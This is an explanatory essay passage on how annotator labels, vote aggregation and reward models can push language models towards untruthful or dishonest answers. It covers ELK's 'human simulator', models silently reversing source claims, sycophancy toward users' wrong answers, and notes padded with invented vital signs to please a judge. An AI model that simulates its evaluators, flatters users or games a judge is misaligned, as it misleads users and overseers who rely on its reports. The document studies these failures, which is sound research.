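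A more useful answer would be "Two of the three people who checked think the lead level was above the limit, and two think the limit applied, but only one thinks both." The vote shares and the per-annotator labels contain every number in that sentence, but neither target rewards a model for writing it, because both assign numbers only to individual claims.

### Truth, popularity and informed disagreement

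Different evidence settles each of the statements "R is true", "most people asked think R is true" and "informed people disagree about R". Laboratory records and the text of the regulation settle the first, and a count of answers settles the second. The third requires knowing what evidence each person saw and whether they would still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

Suppose 70 of 100 residents surveyed think boiling removes lead from water. Most of the people asked believe the claim, but it is false, and chemists don't disagree about it. Now suppose two water lawyers have read every document and still disagree about whether the limit covered the city's samples. That is informed disagreement, even if none of the residents has thought about the question.

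A vote-share target can confuse these statements because it is a single number with no record of what it measures. If the training question is "Is R true?" and the target is one third, the model learns to answer a question about truth with the share of annotators who accept R. It may then tell a user that there is a 33% chance the city broke the limit, although a vote share is not a probability of truth. If the developer changes the question to "What share of annotators would accept R?", the same target becomes an accurate answer, and the developer can check it by recruiting more annotators.

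Changing the question doesn't help with informed disagreement. A share of one third can come from three people who each read a different page or from three experts who have read everything. A model that learns to describe every split vote as "experts disagree" will present public misconceptions as open questions.

### Reporting a source or correcting it

The statement "This document says R is true" can also be true when R is false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report a source accurately when it contradicts what they have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair differ only in the central claim, which fits the models' knowledge or values in one version and conflicts with them in the other. Both versions present the claim as the finding of a large study.

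The models had to summarise each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note of disagreement. All 22 models were less faithful to the conflicting versions, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries reversed the claim without telling the reader. For example, one document stated that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o was instructed to report only what the document stated, but it wrote that the study had found evidence refuting this. That misreported the document, although it was closer to the truth about radiation.

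Preference training made such reversals more common. After learning from example answers, one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, silently reversed 6.2% of the conflicting claims on safety-related topics. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it reversed 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues then used the Tulu 3 reward model to score pairs of answers, one faithful to the document and one not. They wrote both answers from fixed templates so that style wouldn't affect the scores.

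| Topic of the document | Pairs in which the faithful answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Political, moral and open scientific questions | 97.4% |
| Hard mathematics | 95.7% |
| Scientific misinformation | 68.3% |
| Health and safety misinformation | 50.0% |
| Ordinary facts, stated falsely | 23.1% |

The reward model therefore favoured faithful answers on most topics, but on false statements of ordinary fact it usually preferred the correction. Zahraei and colleagues think it gave those corrections credit for good writing. A second test used answers that models had written themselves and found no significant preference either way on safety-related topics. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the preferences it used.

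After the preference pairs were rebuilt so that the faithful summary was always preferred, the gap in a smaller Tulu 3 model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points. The experiment didn't measure whether the model became less safe or less capable. Telling models to report only the source's content made most of them more faithful, but it made four of fifteen less so. Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness fell by 26 percentage points on social topics. It had often reported the claim and then added a separate disclaimer, which the instruction ruled out. Such a disclaimer lets one answer be accurate about both the source and the world.

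### How predicting annotators could produce dishonest answers

The targets in the table can make a model untruthful by giving it wrong labels. A further argument, with four premises, is that they can also make it dishonest:

1. Training rewards a model for matching the output of the labelling procedure, whether or not that output is true.
2. The procedure sometimes makes mistakes that follow a pattern.
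3. A capable model can learn to estimate both what is true and what the procedure will say.
4. Where the two differ, the model gets a better training score by giving the procedure's verdict.

It follows that the model may learn to report the verdict even when its own estimate is that the verdict is wrong.

Annotators' mistakes matter more when they are patterned than when they are random, because a model can lower its loss by learning to predict them. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 claims, all clearly true or false to a model that reads the full evidence. In 100 cases, the decisive notice is in an appendix that annotators rarely open, so the majority label is wrong. A model that recognises these cases and predicts every label with 99% confidence has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.01. If it reports the truth with 99% confidence instead, its loss is 0.47. Lowering its confidence equally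 on every claim can reduce that loss to 0.33 at best, at 90% confidence.

If the 100 wrong labels were random, no model could predict which new labels would be wrong. Reporting the truth with 90% confidence would then give the lowest possible loss. Random mistakes therefore lower a model's confidence without rewarding it for stating falsehoods, as patterned mistakes do.

Aggregation can turn random mistakes into systematic ones. For example, if each member of a large group has a 0.7 chance of judging each premise correctly, the group will almost always reject a true "P and Q". A model trained on such conclusion-based verdicts could learn that "no" is the rewarded answer to a compound claim, even when it can tell that both parts are true.

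To support the third premise, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover truth-related information from a model's internal activity. These findings make the premise plausible, but they don't establish that a particular model's estimates are better than its annotators' on the claims the annotators get wrong.

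### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed this concern in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, has access to everything the first part has worked out and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter by watching the footage and labelling the right answers.

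A reporter could learn to answer questions about the diamond in two ways. A direct translator looks up the system's own estimate of where the diamond is and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

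If the people labelling the footage ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. If they make none, both reporters give the same answers throughout training, so the data doesn't determine which one the developer gets. In the tap-water case, a direct translator would give the model's own estimate of R, while a human simulator would estimate how three annotators with limited time would vote, then apply the developer's aggregation rule.

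Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this into a mathematical argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. They prove that if a model is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable way to encourage honesty, provided the rewards are correct.

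Their other theorems cover evaluators that can be wrong. A "robustly capable" model earns the highest possible reward in every situation, including ones that never occurred in training. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model simulates the evaluator. This is close to true by definition, since a model that always maximises an evaluator's approval will give the answers the evaluator approves of.

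The more surprising theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour some robustly capable models over others, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to spot faulty code using an engineer's correct labels. It might learn to recognise either faulty code or code the engineer would call faulty. The difference appears only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

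The discursive dilemma adds a complication that these theorems don't cover. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, a model could honestly answer "yes" to P, "yes" to Q and "no" to R if it gave them probabilities such as two thirds, two thirds and one third. But honesty also requires the model's stated confidence to match its beliefs, and hard labels push it towards certainty in all three answers. If a model with coherent beliefs is 99% sure of P and 99% sure of Q, it must be at least 98% sure of R, so it can't reproduce the majority labels with near certainty without misreporting its confidence in at least one claim.

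### Why a model might report the truth anyway

One objection is that models may generalise towards the truth even from flawed labels, because correct answers follow from common principles while each error has to be learned separately. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program that generated the errors could have produced, then calculated what share of the model's probability went to the correct solution rather than to any of these. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

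When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% of the probability in a model with 86 million parameters. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, so these models had essentially no preference between correct and false solutions. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied how errors were selected for the training data. When the selection followed a pattern the models could learn, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to about 43%.

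These results give limited support to the objection for random mistakes and to the argument for patterned ones. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth even with random errors. One false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in a problem, left the correct solution with 55.6%. The experiment also measured only what the models were likely to write, so it can't show whether any of them had a correct estimate but wrote something else.

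*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It compares a model's stated probability with the belief that best explains many of its other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. Weaker models' stated probabilities were significantly less predictive. A capable model's statements and behaviour therefore usually agree. But a human simulator could also pass this test if all its responses followed the annotators' likely verdict, because the inferred belief would then match that verdict too.

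Another objection is that developers can train a model on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or claims that a laboratory record settles, and rely on honesty to carry over to other questions. Christiano and colleagues replied that the human simulator would also answer the checkable questions correctly. Friedl and colleagues proved the same point for a training method that favors neither the simulator nor an honest model.

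Real training methods are biased towards some solutions over others, so the theorem doesn't settle what will happen. If the labels contain no mistakes, a model gains nothing by adding a step that works out how people would go wrong, which favours the direct translator. But a language model begins by learning to predict text that people wrote, so it has had a lot of practice at predicting what people would say. We can't tell from this reasoning alone which tendency is stronger.

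A developer can test whether a model is simulating its annotators by setting aside claims that have known answers but that annotators are likely to get wrong. For example, annotators could label claims using a summary of the year's water tests that leaves out the worst month. If the model has the full laboratory table and still repeats the annotators' errors, either it is simulating them or it can't read the table. Asking it separately about individual figures would help show which.

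One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator tends to give the same answer whenever people would see the same footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter picks at random among the situations a person would consider possible, which makes its answers vary but no more honest.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead tells the model, during training, how reliable the evaluator behind each label was. At deployment, the developer asks for an ideal evaluator's verdict. In the tap-water case, some labels might come from one hurried annotator, others from three annotators, and others from a chemist with every document. The developer hopes the model learns how verdicts change as evaluators improve and extends that trend beyond the best evaluator in its training data. But the model could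 learn that "ideal" means that best evaluator, and it would then reproduce any mistakes the chemist makes.

### Rewarding agreement with the user

Flattery is a simple case in which a judge's mistakes are easy to predict. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The paper then calculated that training on scores from a judge instructed to reward agreement with the user would raise this error rate to 37.7%.

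The calculation used the e^(βr) formula from preference training, with β set to 4. If a flattering answer scores one point more than the correct one, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the correct one by about 55, enough to raise a 3% chance to 63%. The original model strongly favoured the correct answers, so the reward caused the new errors.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested how many correct labels the judge would need. They replaced the judge's score with the true score for each answer they labelled.

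| How they chose the answers to label | Error after 256 labels |
|---|---|
| At random from the model's ordinary answers | above 33% |
| With extra weight on answers that training would make more likely | 2.1% |

Ordinary sampling left the judge's preference for flattery in place because 97% of the labels went to answers that were already correct. Labeling both answers to every question would take about 450 draws with the weighted method and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

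The researchers told the judge to reward flattery, so the rise in errors doesn't show how strongly ordinary annotators reward it. The corrections also applied only to the labelled answers. The experiment therefore measured how well researchers can find a judge's mistakes on a labelling budget, and did not test whether honesty spreads to new questions.

In their other experiment, they trained a small model to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, using an automatic judge that rewarded complete notes. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Another model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. With eight ordinary notes, the share of notes that contained three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. With eight notes from the weighted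 method, it fell to 1.0%. A language model stood in for the expert physician, so its mistakes could have affected these figures.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also avoid false statements by declining to answer, but the usual rewards discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can never hurt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the rewards to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, which is above zero only when

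p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 10, when it is more than 91% sure.

Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers wasn't enough to make it decline to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues described penalties of up to 100 points to 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even when always declining would have earned a higher score.

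Training with the penalty worked better. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems and tested it on 2,538 others, with 16 attempts at each.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed most of the remaining wrong answers, but the model then declined many questions it would have answered correctly. On a separate set of logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led a smaller model to decline everything. A developer can still pass declined questions to another model or to a person with more expertise.

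All of these questions had an answer key. If annotators set the key by vote, the reward depends on whether an answer matches their verdict. Suppose a model gives R a 90% chance of being true but an 80% chance of being voted "false". Its expected rewards are as follows.

| Answer | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "R is true" | −0.6 | −3.8 |
| "R is false" | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

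Training rewards the model for a statement it considers false when the penalty is small, and for claiming not to know when the penalty is large, so its honest answer isn't the best choice in either case. Peer-prediction training doesn't need a fixed verdict, but it can also reward a shared misconception.

Whether a model should decline to answer is easiest to judge when the question contains all the relevant evidence. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, define honesty in this setting as giving a conclusion only when it follows from the stated premises. If R follows only from P and Q together, and the question gives only P, the honest answer is that R can't be deduced. They wrote algebra and logic problems and made half of them unanswerable by removing or changing a step, so a model that always declined would fail the other half.

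Three small models did badly before any special training. On answerable algebra problems, accuracy fell almost to zero when the solution needed more than six steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning also worked poorly, because when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues added a correct worked solution to each group of attempts and report much better results. A model trained on premise labels needs this kind of skill to answer questions about R, because it has to deduce R when it has both P and Q and stop when either is missing.

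### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In their published guidelines, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its models to report what most annotators would say. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to describe significant views fairly when a topic has several, particularly views that reliable sources support. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also says the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't change with the user's phrasing, which rules out the flattery in the trivia experiment.

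In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on truly contested questions, but to avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

The two approaches could lead a model to emphasize different things in the tap-water case. Suppose the regulator has announced that the limit didn't cover the city's samples, but the text of the regulation appears to cover them. OpenAI's wording gives the regulator's view prominence because the regulator is normally a reliable source. Anthropic's wording more directly allows the model to conclude that the regulator is wrong. Under either set of guidelines, the model should explain that the dispute is about whether the limit applied, rather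 than give a flat "no" based on a two-to-one vote.

Predictable mistakes can still affect a model trained to follow guidelines, because people or other models must judge whether each answer is accurate and balanced. If those judges consistently mistake a popular error for a clear fact, the model can get a higher score by repeating the error.
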